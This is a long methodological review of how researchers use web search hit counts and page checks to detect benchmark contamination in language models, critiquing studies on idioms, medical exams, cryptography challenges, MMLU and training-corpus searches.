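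Even the positive correlations are weak evidence of contamination. Pages where linguists discuss a feature by name may not contain the answer for any particular language. Arčon and colleagues think the models retrieved little directly from the database, because the models' accuracy was so low. GPT-4o averaged 36.7%, while always choosing the most common answer to each question would have scored 53.9%.

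#### Medical exams

In *AI chatbots show promise but limitations on UK medical exam questions*, Sadeq, Ghorab and colleagues (2024) gave seven chatbots 423 practice questions from British medical exams. Two researchers searched for each question using both a single sentence and the full text. They found seven questions in C4 and 18 on Google with a date before 2022.

Six of the seven chatbots scored higher on the seven C4 questions than on the rest, but with so few questions, one answer changes a score by 14 percentage points. All the C4 questions came from obstetrics and gynaecology, so the fairest comparison is with the 11 questions in that specialty that the researchers didn't find anywhere. The chatbots averaged 78% on the C4 questions and 52% on those 11. This gap is bigger than the one Sadeq and colleagues report between the C4 questions and all others (78% to 64%). It suggests contamination,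 but 18 questions are too few to confirm it.

By contrast, all seven chatbots did worse on the Google questions, averaging 52% against 65% on the rest. Claude, for example, got 6 of the 18 right, or 33%, compared with 67% on the rest. Twelve of the 18 were about ophthalmology, but that doesn't explain Claude's result, because it scored 72% on the ophthalmology questions that the researchers had not found online. Perhaps these 18 questions were harder. Sadeq and colleagues say that the Google questions showed no correlation with performance, which understates how consistently the chatbots scored lower on them.

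*INS-ActBench* (2026), a test of actuarial knowledge, used a similar check on a 5% sample of its knowledge questions. It searched Google for three 13-word strings from each question and counted the question as highly exposed if the official exam page appeared in the top ten results. About 7% of the sample was highly exposed. The paper concludes, partly from this check, that contamination had limited impact, but with so few highly exposed questions, the check could have missed a substantial effect.

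#### Cryptography challenges

*AICrypto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 150 challenges from hacking competitions, in which the model has to break a flawed encryption scheme and recover a hidden message. The split was more balanced in this study, with official solutions online for 85 of the challenges and none for the other 65. If the models had learned from the solutions, they should have done better on the 85.

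All 17 models did worse on challenges with official solutions than on those without. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, solved 47% of the challenges with official solutions and 68% of those without. GPT-4.1 solved 20% and 29%. Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination has not meaningfully inflated the scores.

I don't think the comparison can support that conclusion. Gemini's 21-point gap is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance, and having a solution in the training data would hardly make a model that much worse. The two groups of challenges must differ in some other way, most likely in difficulty, and that difference could hide a benefit from contamination.

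Wang and colleagues collected the success rates of the top ten human competitors for 100 of the challenges, and could use these to compare challenges of similar difficulty. Dates also matter because 102 of the challenges come from 2024 or later, and a model cannot have learned from a solution posted after its training cutoff. Competitors often publish solutions, so some of the 65 challenges may have had unofficial solutions online.

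### What separates the positive results from the null ones?

| Study | What the researchers looked for online | Units compared | Association with performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Ten-word strings from the book | 571 books | Positive, strongest for older books |
| Bombieri and colleagues | Concept name together with its code | Thousands of concepts | Positive |
| Roberts and colleagues | Problem title or number | 8,116 Codeforces and 837 Project Euler problems | Positive before the cutoff |
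| Arčon and colleagues | Name of the grammatical feature | 9 domains | Positive for two models, near zero for one |
| Sadeq and colleagues | Sentence or full question | 7 or 18 questions against the rest | Mostly positive for C4, negative for Google |
| Wang and colleagues | Official solution | 85 challenges against 65 | Negative |
| Gluck and colleagues | The idiom alone | Probably 200 idioms | Weakly negative |

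One possible explanation is that online presence matters only when the model can answer from memory. Chang and colleagues provide good evidence for this from two further tasks they gave GPT-4 on the same books. The first was to guess a novel's year of publication from a passage, which a model that knows the book can recall. GPT-4 was off by an average of 0.6 years for the tenth of books it had memorised best and 14.5 years for the tenth it had memorised least. The second was to estimate how much time passes in the passage, which the model has to work out from the text even if it knows the book. Memorisation made no clear difference to these estimates. Their rank correlation with human judgements was 0.50 for the best-memorised tenth and 0.27 for the least-memorised tenth, with wide, overlapping intervals, and 0.47 and 0.46 for the top and bottom fifths.

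Counting letters is a more extreme case. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) reports correlations close to zero between how common a word is and how many mistakes models make when counting its letters. Models made more mistakes on longer words, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.59. Common words appear millions of times on the web, but rarely with a count of each letter in them.

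Recall doesn't explain all of the results, though. Roberts and colleagues also asked the models for a problem's title given only its number, which is purely a test of memory. GitHub Presence had no effect on how well they did. It was negatively associated with performance on Codeforces tags, short labels that describe a problem's method or difficulty. Roberts and colleagues suggest that people may copy the tags less often because they aren't part of the main problem description. The result for titles is harder to explain, but the count may include pages with only the title or only the number, and a model couldn't learn to connect the two from those pages.

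The length of the search string doesn't explain the differences between the studies very well either. Roberts and colleagues found an association with titles and numbers, while Sadeq and colleagues searched for whole sentences and found lower scores on the Google matches. Longer strings avoid some false matches, such as literal uses of an idiom, but they can miss real copies. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) counts exact matches in the training data of open models, where a different quotation mark or line break prevents a match. A 140-word paragraph typically returns zero matches, so the paper searches for single sentences.

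It seems to matter more whether the pages a search finds are likely to contain the answer. A page with ten words from a novel may hold the rest of the chapter, including the characters' names, and a page that pairs a concept with its code contains the answer by definition. A page that uses an idiom usually doesn't explain it. *AICrypto* is the obvious exception, since an official solution effectively gives the answer, but its two groups of challenges were probably not equally hard.

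Small samples account for some of the remaining differences. For a chatbot that gets about 65% of questions right, the margin of error is roughly 35 percentage points on seven questions and 22 points on 18. With so few questions, contamination that added 10 points to the score would usually go unnoticed. Even in *AICrypto*, with groups of 85 and 65 challenges, the margin of error on the difference between Gemini's two scores is about 16 points.

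## Do search result counts show how often a text is online?

An inaccurate hit count can still be a useful proxy for how common a text is online. Rank correlations use only the order of the items, so texts with more hits just need to be more common online than texts with fewer. Whether they are depends on how search engines produce their counts and on the researcher's exact query.

### Where the number comes from

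A search engine keeps an index, a record of which pages contain which words, spread over many machines. Counting every matching page would take too long, so engines probably count only some of them. Nakov (2007), in *Using the Web as an Implicit Training Set*, a doctoral thesis on analysing English phrases with web counts, describes the likely method, citing the linguist Jean Véronis. The engine scans its index until it has enough results to show, usually ten, and then extrapolates:

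estimated count = matching pages found / share of the index scanned

If an engine finds ten matching pages in the first 2% of its index, it reports an estimate of 10 / 0.02 = 500 pages. Ten pages are a small sample, so even if the engine scanned its index in random order, the true number could easily be from about 200 to 800. If matching pages are more common in the part it scans first, the estimate will be too high.

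Search engines may also count pages they have never visited, because a link on another page contains the search words. Nakov gives an example in which Google reported 10,200 hits for a phrase but could list only 340 pages. At the time, Google listed at most 1,000 results per query, so nobody could check larger counts this way.

Even a list of pages can be incomplete, because Google drops pages that look like duplicates. This is partly why Orduña-Malea and Regazzi (2013), in *U.S. academic libraries*, avoided Google's totals when measuring the size of library websites. Dropping duplicates makes sense for people reading the results, but a contamination test needs to count them.

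### Why the same search gives different counts

Search engines store several copies of their index and don't update them all at once, so the same query can return a different count a moment later if another machine answers it. For this reason, *Is a 'Wirikuta empowerment' of the Huichol measurable on the Internet?* (2014), which tracked words associated with a Mexican people, ran its Google searches on three computers with different internet addresses.

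The count can also differ from the number of results listed. *About the size of Google Scholar* (2014) gives an example from Google's search engine for academic papers. The engine estimated 132 hits for a query, but the sixth page of results was empty, so at ten results per page there were at most 50. Orduña-Malea and Regazzi review work by Uyar, Thelwall and others on how counts fluctuate, depend on the type of query and differ between results pages.

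Some counts are logically impossible. Bagrow and ben-Avraham, in *On the Google-Fame of Scientists and Other Populations*, found 94.2 million hits for "cars" and 8.82 million for "automobiles", but only 80.5 million for pages with either word. The last figure should have been at least 94.2 million. They stopped using the OR operator, which earlier studies of fame had relied on.

Véronis suspected that engines were also exaggerating. According to Nakov, Véronis estimated in 2005 that Google's true index was only 60% of its announced size, and that of Microsoft's MSN Search only 75%. A constant exaggeration wouldn't change the ranking, but inconsistent errors like the one for "cars" can.

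### The case for using counts anyway

Even so, web counts have agreed well with better measurements. In *The Google Similarity Distance*, Cilibrasi and Vitányi defend their use of Google counts by citing a study in which Keller and Lapata searched for rare two-word phrases. The counts correlated well with the phrases' frequency in traditional text collections and with people's judgements of how natural the phrases sounded. *Approximating Document Frequency with Term Count Values* (2008) describes a similar result from Zhu and colleagues, who used the web to estimate how often short word sequences occur. Their estimates were very close to the sequences' frequencies in 103 million words of broadcast news.

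Cilibrasi and Vitányi also compared counts before and after Google's index nearly doubled, from 4.3 to 8.1 billion pages. The share of pages containing "horse" rose only from 0.55% to 0.58%, and the share containing "rider" from 0.146% to 0.151%. Both words are very common, though, so the comparison is weak evidence about phrases with a few hundred hits.

Nakov tested whether unstable counts affect a practical task, working out which words in a three-word phrase belong together, such as the first two in "tumor suppressor protein". Nakov compared 14 methods based on web counts, repeating the searches on several dates in 2005 and once in 2007. With Google, the accuracy of nine of the methods changed by only about 1 to 4 percentage points. With MSN Search, the accuracy of one method that depends on rare strings rose from 75% to 95% in nine days. Asking for 1,000 results instead of ten lowered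 accuracy, even though it should make an engine scan more of its index and improve the estimate.

Most of the differences were not statistically significant, and Nakov concluded that research with web counts is reasonably reproducible. He was replying to Adam Kilgarriff's 2007 essay "Googleology is bad science", which urged linguists to build their own web collections instead of relying on commercial search engines. I think Nakov's evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because the methods mostly compare counts for closely related strings within one phrase, where many errors should cancel out. A contamination test compares counts for unrelated items, which may have very different errors.

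#### How much would random errors matter?

We can estimate this by working with the logarithms of the counts. If the errors are independent of both the true frequencies and the scores, then:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(S² / (S² + E²))

S is the standard deviation of the items' true log frequencies, and E is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose the true frequencies typically differ from the average by a factor of ten, so S = 1 in base-10 logs. If the counts are typically wrong by a factor of two, E = 0.3 and a true correlation of 0.30 shrinks only to 0.29. If the counts are typically wrong by a factor of 30, as in Nakov's example of 10,200 hits and 340 pages, E is about 1.48 and the correlation shrinks to 0.17.

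Errors in the counts weaken a correlation more when the test set has a narrower range of frequencies. If the true frequencies differ from the average by only a factor of two, counts that are wrong by a factor of two reduce a correlation of 0.30 to 0.21.

Random errors weaken a correlation but don't usually reverse it, so they are unlikely to explain the negative correlation that Gluck and colleagues found for Llama. Errors that depend on the benchmark item could reverse the sign, and many of these errors come from the search query.

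### What a query actually counts

For example, a researcher could search for the idiom "spill the beans" (to reveal a secret) in several reasonable ways, and each would count something different.

| Query | What it can find | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| spill the beans, without quotation marks | Pages containing the words, perhaps in other forms or far apart | Includes a recipe that mentions beans and a spill |
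| "spill the beans" | The exact phrase | Misses "spilled the beans"; includes cafés with that name |
| "spilled the beans", "spilling the beans" and so on, added up | Other forms of the verb | Counts a page twice if it has two of the forms |
| "spill the * beans" | Inserted words, as in "spill the proverbial beans" | Works only if the engine supports the asterisk; misses "the beans were spilled" |
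| "spill the beans" "reveal a secret" | Pages that may explain the idiom | Misses definitions in other words, such as "disclose confidential information" |

Quotation marks stop an engine from adding related words, which is why the Wirikuta study used them. They don't guarantee that the matched words form a phrase, because engines ignore punctuation. Nakov found that a search for "health care" matched a page that said "if you care about health, care about fitness".

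Gluck and colleagues searched for only one form of each idiom. Searching for every form gives a fairer comparison between variable idioms and fixed ones. Bagrow and ben-Avraham's example shows that joining the forms with the OR operator, which should count each page only once, can produce nonsensical counts. A safer method is to search for each form separately, save the addresses and remove the repeats. This works only if there are few enough results for the engine to list them all.

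Adding words to a query can filter out unwanted senses. Bagrow and ben-Avraham did this for people's names, adding "physics" for scientists and "movie" for actors. But when they searched for students at their own university, many had no hits with the strictest query. In a contamination test, all the items with no hits would tie for last place.

Longer search strings avoid false matches but may miss altered copies. They also get fewer hits, and Bagrow and ben-Avraham expect small counts to be more accurate. However, search engines limit query length.

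For any query, a search engine counts pages, not occurrences. A page that uses "spill the beans" once adds as much to the count as one that uses it 20 times, although training on the second page exposes a model to the phrase more often.

### Can researchers still repeat these searches?

Microsoft retired its Bing search interface for programmers in August 2025 and directed customers to a service that supplies search results to AI agents. Researchers can no longer rerun automated Bing studies through the original interface. Google's interface was still running when Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues tested it for a study published in 2026. A new study using Google's interface would depend on who can still get access and whether it still covers the whole web.

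A search engine's API may also return fewer results than its public website. Balepur and colleagues found that Google's API returned only a subset of the public results, so a count of zero from an API is weak evidence that a text is not online.

Even with the same interface, repeating a search wouldn't reproduce the original counts, because the web and the index have changed. Some of the new pages will also be too recent for the model to have trained on. For example, a search in December 2026 for a question from a 2020 benchmark will find copies posted long after GPT-3.5 Turbo finished training. Limiting the search by date helps if the engine dates pages correctly. To let others check their work, researchers should publish their queries, search dates and the pages they found, as well as the counts.

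### Searching for the answer and checking the page

Instead of trusting the count, researchers can read the pages. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, automated this for six multiple-choice benchmarks. Their method has four steps:

1. Combine the question and its correct answer into one query, leaving out the wrong options. If the question has a blank, the answer goes into it.
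2. Search Bing, limited to the period in which the model's developer probably collected the training data.
3. Compare the query with the text of each page, using METEOR, a score for how much two texts overlap. An item counts as a match if the page contains more than 75% of the query by this measure, in roughly the same order and within a passage no more than twice as long as the query. Small changes in wording are allowed.
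4. Look up the page's address in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplied over 80% of the training data for GPT-3 and for Meta's first LLaMA models.

The last step needs little storage because it checks only the address. In an earlier version of the paper, Li, Guerin and Lin (2023) put the storage needed at 2.5 terabytes, while Common Crawl grows by about 20 terabytes a month.

For October 2020 to October 2023, the method gave these results:

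| Benchmark | Items | Found with Bing | Page also in Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 13,987 | 4,285 | 4,077 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 10,042 | 1,690 | 1,247 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 1,346 | 618 | 616 |
| Winogrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 1,267 | 54 | 14 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1,221 | 44 | 20 |
| ARC (school science) | 1,172 | 372 | 336 |

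The address check made little difference for the exam questions, but it removed about a quarter of the HellaSwag matches and three quarters of the few Winogrande matches.

#### Separating questions from answers

The method's biggest advantage over a raw count is that it distinguishes pages with the answer from pages with only the question. Li and colleagues tested 15 models on MMLU, and all of them did worse on questions that were online without an answer than on questions not found online. The gap was 9 to 15 percentage points for 14 of the models. When the answer was online too, scores were within 3 points of those for questions not found, some higher and some lower.

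Li and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of these questions explains why nobody had posted solutions to them. A hit count for the question alone would combine them with questions that do have posted solutions, and the harder questions could then hide any benefit from those solutions.

#### How accurate is the method?

Li and colleagues compared their results with Meta's published contamination figures for Llama 2, which covered only two benchmarks. They flagged 8.3% of HellaSwag, and Meta flagged 8.4%. For MMLU, they flagged 9.7% (8.7% in the 2023 version of their paper), and Meta flagged 11%. This is encouraging, but two methods can flag the same percentage of a test and disagree about which items are contaminated, and a correlation between exposure and score depends on identifying those items correctly.

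The address check shows that Common Crawl has archived a page, but not that the archived version contained the question. Someone may have added the question to a forum thread after the archive copied it. Li and colleagues also can't search for long reading passages, because query length is limited, or find training data that was never on the public web. The method was affordable while the Bing interface was available, at about $10 per 1,000 queries.

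### Having a model read the results

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) replaced the overlap score with a language model. The toolkit searches for the question and its correct answer, then uses OpenAI's GPT-5 to check whether any result contains the item word for word or nearly so. A page that only gives the relevant facts doesn't count. A model can recognise matches that a string search would miss because of layout changes, and its explanation of each decision makes mistakes easier to find.

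To test the method, one researcher looked for 229 questions by hand on Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Brave. A second researcher checked 50 of them and agreed on 84%, so the answer key is itself imperfect. Balepur and colleagues report accuracy and F1 scores, which combine misses and false alarms. From these we can work out how many items each method got right:

| Method | Flagged, of 123 items that people found online | Flagged, of 106 that people did not find |
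|---|---|---|
| Google, GPT-5 reads the results | 69 | 12 |
| Google, any result counts as a match | 78 | 17 |
| Brave, GPT-5 reads the results | 20 | 2 |
| Exact question in Olmo 2's training data | 97 | 75 |
| Exact question in C4 | 120 | 97 |

Having GPT-5 read the search results made little difference to overall accuracy. Counting any result as a match was right for 167 items, compared with 163 for GPT-5. The main problem was that Google's interface returned nothing for 45 of the 123 items that people had found. The choice of search engine mattered much more than whether GPT-5 read the results, since GPT-5 found more than three times as many items with Google as with Brave.

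#### What counts as a copy?

The two methods give very different results for HellaSwag. Li and colleagues found 12.4% of it in Common Crawl, while Balepur and colleagues flagged almost none of the 1,000 items they sampled. But Balepur and colleagues flagged more of MMLU (45% against 29.1%) and ARC (38% against 28.7%), so their method isn't simply stricter. Some of the extra matches may be copies posted since 2023.

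Part of the explanation for HellaSwag may be that many of its passages come from the how-to website WikiHow. An article there can contain both the passage and its correct continuation without looking like a test question. Li and colleagues would count that as a match, but a model told to look for the test item might not. For contamination, I think Li and colleagues' rule is better, because a model trained on the article has seen the right answer.

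Balepur and colleagues conclude that models tend to do better on contaminated questions, but their averages for the 12 benchmarks support this only weakly (78% on flagged questions and 76% on the rest). On MMLU the difference was large (85% against 75%), but on eight of the 12 benchmarks models scored lower on the flagged questions. A search that missed 54 of the 123 known copies would have left many contaminated questions in the supposedly clean group, making any real effect look smaller.

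#### Comparison with searching training data directly

The last two rows of the table come from Infini-gram, a tool that searches open training corpora for exact strings. Balepur and colleagues conclude from its low accuracy that web search is better for finding out whether a question is online. That conclusion holds, but the answer key was based on what people could find on the web, not what was in the corpus. If a question was in Olmo 2's training data but has since disappeared from the web, an Infini-gram match correctly indicates contamination but counts as an error in the table.

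The search of C4 flagged 217 of the 229 questions, which is hard to believe because C4 was crawled in April 2019 and the sample includes questions from benchmarks published as late as 2025. One likely reason is that the search used the questions without their answers, and some questions are very short. One reads, in full, "Experiments are performed in the", which could appear in many unrelated texts, in a training corpus as well as on the web.

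## Does the training data contain what a search engine finds?

Gluck and colleagues assumed that GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 had seen almost the entire internet. No developer trains a model on that much text, but the hit-count test can work with far less. It needs only that texts with more copies on the web tend to have more copies in the training data. For any one text:

copies in the training data = copies on the web × share that the developer keeps

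If the training data includes about the same share of each text's online copies, ranking texts by hit count still works even when that share is tiny. Suppose a developer keeps a random 2% of all pages. A phrase on 10,000 web pages will be on about 200 pages of the training data, and a phrase on 1,000 web pages will be on about 20. But a question with only ten copies online has an 82% chance of being left out entirely, and one with 100 copies still has a 13% chance. A partial crawl therefore makes the test less reliable for exam questions, which may have only a few copies each, than for idioms.

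A text with more search hits can appear on fewer pages in the training data if the developer keeps a smaller share of the pages that contain it. Suppose one idiom appears on 10,000 pages, mostly shop listings and spam, and the developer keeps 1% of them. Another appears on 1,000 pages, mostly essays, and the developer keeps 15%. The training data then has 100 pages with the first idiom and 150 with the second, although the first has ten times as many hits.

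### Filters and duplicate removal

Developers filter out many web pages before training. Most of the pretraining corpus in *Olmo 3* (2025) comes from Common Crawl. The developers started with 252.6 billion documents and removed pages that had banned words in their addresses, were very short or very long, contained few letters or digits, repeated themselves a lot, or were not in English. That left 38.7 billion documents, or 15.1%. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that DCLM-baseline, another open corpus, keeps 2.1% of the original text after duplicate removal and filtering with a quality classifier.

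A quality filter can keep more of the material that tests draw on. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) searched samples of training data for items from 12 benchmarks. For nine of them, under 0.3% of items matched in any sample. The other three (MMLU, BoolQ and SciQ) matched most often in FineWeb-Edu, a corpus filtered for educational content. The overlap came from encyclopaedic passages, not leaked answers, so the filter had increased exposure to background material for the questions.

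Removing duplicates affects some items much more than others. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), which describes a family of small models for personal devices, reports deleting identical documents and then documents with nearly the same meaning. This removed 11.6% of the text, mostly pages that appeared in more than one dataset derived from Common Crawl. An idiom such as "under the weather" would keep most of its occurrences, because people use it on thousands of different pages. An exam question with 50 hits, all reposts of one page, could be left with a single copy, the same as a question that someone posted once.

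Some developers also remove known test items. *MobileLLM-R2* deleted the 2.3 million documents that shared 13 consecutive words with an item from any of its benchmarks. *FLUX* (2026) removed only exact and near-exact matches to nine benchmarks from a dataset of about 62 million documents, and found 243, including 117 for MMLU. *MobileLLM-R2*'s looser matching rule probably explains much of the difference.

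After developers remove test questions from the training data, a question can have hundreds of search hits but no exact copy in that data. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, fragments of solutions and synthetic examples may remain. Gluck and colleagues' test set was probably not removed in this way, because they published it after both models had been trained.

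#### When the whole test file gets in

The opposite can also happen. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four base models, which have had pretraining but little or no training as assistants. Each model received some solved examples and a test question, and kept writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued with more questions from the same test, in their original order and with the answers. The study counted an item as leaked only if the question, any options and the reference answer all matched, ignoring capitalization and spacing. By that rule, ERNIE reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval (programming problems), 85.4% of OpenBookQA (school science) and 80.1% of GSM8K (school mathematics). DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval, none of OpenBookQA and 0.8% of GSM8K.

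The preserved order suggests that the test file itself was in ERNIE's training data. If so, the hit-count test would fail, as with websites that list idioms, because every item would have appeared in the training data about equally often.

### What developers disclose about their sources

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the amount of text as more than 10 trillion tokens. Common Crawl is the only dataset it names. The other sources include:

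- pages collected by OpenAI's own crawler, GPTBot, between about March 2013 and May 2026
- archives from partners that are not publicly available, and other private datasets
- conversations with users of ChatGPT and other products, subject to their settings
- synthetic text, written by earlier OpenAI models and others
- material that OpenAI and its suppliers created for training, some of it with experienced professionals

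Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a similar mixture, plus "acquired physical texts", presumably printed books. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers the same broad categories as the company's European summary.

A model may have trained on text that now gets no hits because it came from a private archive, a printed book, or a web page that was crawled in 2015 and no longer exists. Blocked pages cause the opposite error. OpenAI says GPTBot is designed to obey websites' instructions not to crawl them and not to get around paywalls. If such a site admits Google, its pages add to the hit count but may never reach the model. OpenAI also takes steps to apply these opt-outs to public datasets, so Common Crawl won't necessarily supply the missing pages.

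The summaries don't let outsiders work out how large these errors are. AIAL, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades them for transparency and usefulness. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, and that most had not specified which version of Common Crawl they used. A researcher who knew the version could at least search the right crawl for test items. AIAL's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now includes 80 summaries and 46 models that seem to need one but don't have one. GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while the French developer Pleias, which has released open training data, gets an A+ for both on one of its summaries.

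This is partly because the summaries have a different purpose. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that they should help copyright holders find out what kinds of content a developer used. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says in its summary whether it removed benchmark items.

### Do hit counts agree with corpus counts?

The best check would be to count how often each text in a set appears on the web and in a training corpus, then correlate the two counts. Two studies from 2026 come close to doing this.

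#### Academic papers

*Dreaming Up Authors* searched Google for academic papers by title and author and obtained hit counts for 5,179 of them. It also counted how often each title appeared together with its first author in two open corpora, including the one used for Olmo 2. It compared both counts with the papers' citations but did not compare the two counts with each other.

| Citations | Median Google hits | Mean Google hits without the top fifth | Median count in the Olmo 2 corpus | Mean count in the Olmo 2 corpus |
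|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 2 | 3.2 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 65–128 | 3 | 3.4 | 0 | 3.25 |
| 513–1,024 | 6.5 | 22.6 | 0 | 34.4 |
| Over 4,096 | 182 | 282 | 4.5 | 661 |

The researchers left out the highest fifth of hit counts in each group because a few searches had returned far too many hits. One paper with no citations, H. White's "Is this tragic or comic", had 49.3 million hits, and the raw mean for the least-cited group was 197,239. The medians, which need no trimming, also rise with citations, but only for papers with more than 128 citations. For the others, about 96% of the 1.92 million papers in the full dataset, the median stays at 2 or 3 hits, so hit counts mainly separate famous papers from the rest.

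Group averages can't show whether the two counts agree for individual papers. Both could rise with citations and still be unrelated among papers with the same number of citations. The data should allow a paper-by-paper correlation, though most of the corpus counts are zero and some of those zeros are probably wrong. When the researchers capitalised every word of the titles, the mean count for the most-cited group fell from 661 to 18.

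#### People, places and products

Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted how often each of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products appeared in Olmo 3's training data, then correlated the counts with views of each one's Wikipedia page. Page views measure popularity, though, not how many pages mention something.

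The average rank correlation was 0.755, which looks like strong support for using popularity as a proxy. But the way they chose the items accounts for most of it. From a sample of 5,000 for each type, they kept the 200 with the lowest counts in the corpus and the 200 with the highest. Suppose page views did nothing except tell these two groups apart, and ordered the items within each group at random. The average ranks of the groups would be 100 above and below the overall average, and the variance of 400 ranks is about 13,333, so the expected correlation would be:

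rho = 100² / 13,333 = 0.75

The average correlation was only 0.10 among the rare items and 0.41 among the common ones. For common items, correlations ranged from 0.16 for artworks to 0.70 for places. A test set usually resembles one of these groups more than both combined. Gluck and colleagues' idioms, for example, are nearly all fairly common, so a proxy that only separates common items from obscure ones would be of little use for them.

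The Olmo models' popularity judgments were slightly more informative. Mozafari and colleagues repeatedly prompted the larger model to pick the more popular of two items, then built a ranking from its answers. That ranking's correlation with the corpus counts was 0.31 within the rare group and 0.51 within the common group.

#### Test questions

Balepur and colleagues' search for 229 test questions also allows an item-by-item comparison of presence, but not of frequency. Olmo 2's training data had exact matches for 79% of the questions that people had found online and 71% of the others, a difference of only about 1.4 standard errors. Even allowing for accidental matches, this gives little reason to think web searches reliably identify which questions are in a corpus.

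### How much of a benchmark is in a real corpus?

In *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a search tool that can handle much larger collections of text than earlier tools, and used it to look for 24 benchmarks in two training corpora and in recent Common Crawl snapshots. For most benchmarks they searched for each item's question, and for reading tests the passage. They took every 50-character string in that text that starts at the beginning of a word, and called the item "dirty" if at least 80% of those strings appeared anywhere in the corpus.

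| Dirty items | The Pile (to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (to 2022) | Common Crawl, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13.2% | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.4% | 32.6% | 11.9% |
| OpenBookQA | 10.8% | 15.6% | 14.6% |
| SQuAD (passages) | 2.8% | 40.1% | 2.7% |
| GSM8K | 0.0% | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| HellaSwag | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The 2025 crawl contains the most GSM8K test items, but only half as many MMLU items as DCLM-baseline, even though people had had longer to post them. Xu and colleagues think this is because DCLM-baseline is larger and is a high-quality selection from a decade of crawls, whereas the 2025 data is a single unfiltered crawl. Size can't be the whole explanation, since DCLM-baseline has less than twice as much text but 15 times the share of SQuAD passages. A decade of crawls can include pages that were online only briefly, or that Common Crawl reached one year and missed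 the next. Nobody has searched the unfiltered crawls from the same decade, so the effect of the quality filter is unknown.

The share of a benchmark that appears in a single crawl can vary enormously. The *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, a website that Xu and colleagues maintain, now covers six crawls from 2025. One crawl contained 0.7% of GSM8K, and the next one on the list contained 74.2%. Between the same two crawls, the share of MGSM, a set of GSM8K problems in several languages, rose from 0.8% to 72.8%. The later crawl probably happened to pick up a copy of most of the test. A developer who used only that crawl would have had most of GSM8K in the raw data, while one who used only the crawl before would have had almost none. A tester could not distinguish the two developers' models using hit counts from the same year.

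The corpora also differ in how often dirty items appear with their answers. Xu and colleagues used a language model to sort these items. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% of them appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format, and 10.9% appeared with no answer. In the January 2025 crawl, the figures were 58% and 30.2%.

Xu and colleagues found no HellaSwag items in any of the three, while Li and colleagues traced many to pages in Common Crawl. The results may differ because the matching in the three was exact and case-sensitive.

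### Does web search miss most of the contamination?

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, conclude that the training data does contain what a search engine finds. They tested 513 questions, nine from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, in two ways.

The web test searched for the first 150 characters of each question and checked the top five snippets. It flagged a question if the snippets contained both the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. It flagged 13.8% of the questions.

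For the behavioural test, Reddy and Karmakar gave six models two tasks. In one, the model saw a question with one wrong option hidden and had to write that option. In the other, it had to fill in a missing word from the question. They counted a question as contaminated if the model reproduced at least half of the hidden option's words or got the missing word exactly right. On average, this flagged 72.5% of the questions. They interpret the gap between this figure and the web search result as memorised material that web searches can't find.

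The methods don't support that interpretation. A model can often guess a missing word without having seen the question, as anyone could with "Plants make sugar from sunlight by a process called ____". Reddy and Karmakar put the chance of a correct guess at about 0.002%, which would be right only if the model picked a word at random from its vocabulary. Wrong options can also be easy to guess. If the visible options are "increases", "decreases" and "stays the same and then increases", half the words of the fourth may be obvious. Reddy and Karmakar didn't give the models similar questions that no model could have seen, so they can't tell how much of the 72.5% is guesswork.

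The two tasks also flag the same questions as contaminated only slightly more often than chance would predict. GPT-4o got a partial match on 37.6% of the hidden options, the exact word for 62.1% of the questions, and at least one of the two for 72.9%, so it succeeded at both on 26.8%. If the tasks were unrelated, it would have succeeded at both on about 23.3% (0.376 × 0.621). A model that had memorised a question with its options should often succeed at both, so memorisation should have produced a larger overlap. Patchy memory could explain the small overlap, but guessing explains it at least as well.

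The figures for DeepSeek-R1 suggest a technical fault. It had the most partial matches of any model (76.6%) but no exact matches in either task. On a separate set of MMLU questions it scored 29.2%, when random guessing would give 25%. Reddy and Karmakar argue that it had stored the ideas in the questions without the wording. A simpler explanation is that their scoring program couldn't parse its long answers. Leaving DeepSeek-R1 out lowers the average only slightly, to 71.7%.

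The web figure is probably too low as well. Five snippets are a small part of what a search can find, and both Li and colleagues and Balepur and colleagues found more than twice as much of MMLU online. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four other models, all base models, and found that none wrote out more than 6.9% of MMLU. The share a model writes out is a minimum, since it can remember a question without reciting it. The true figure for the six models could be well above 13.8%, but the 72.5% is not a reliable estimate of it.

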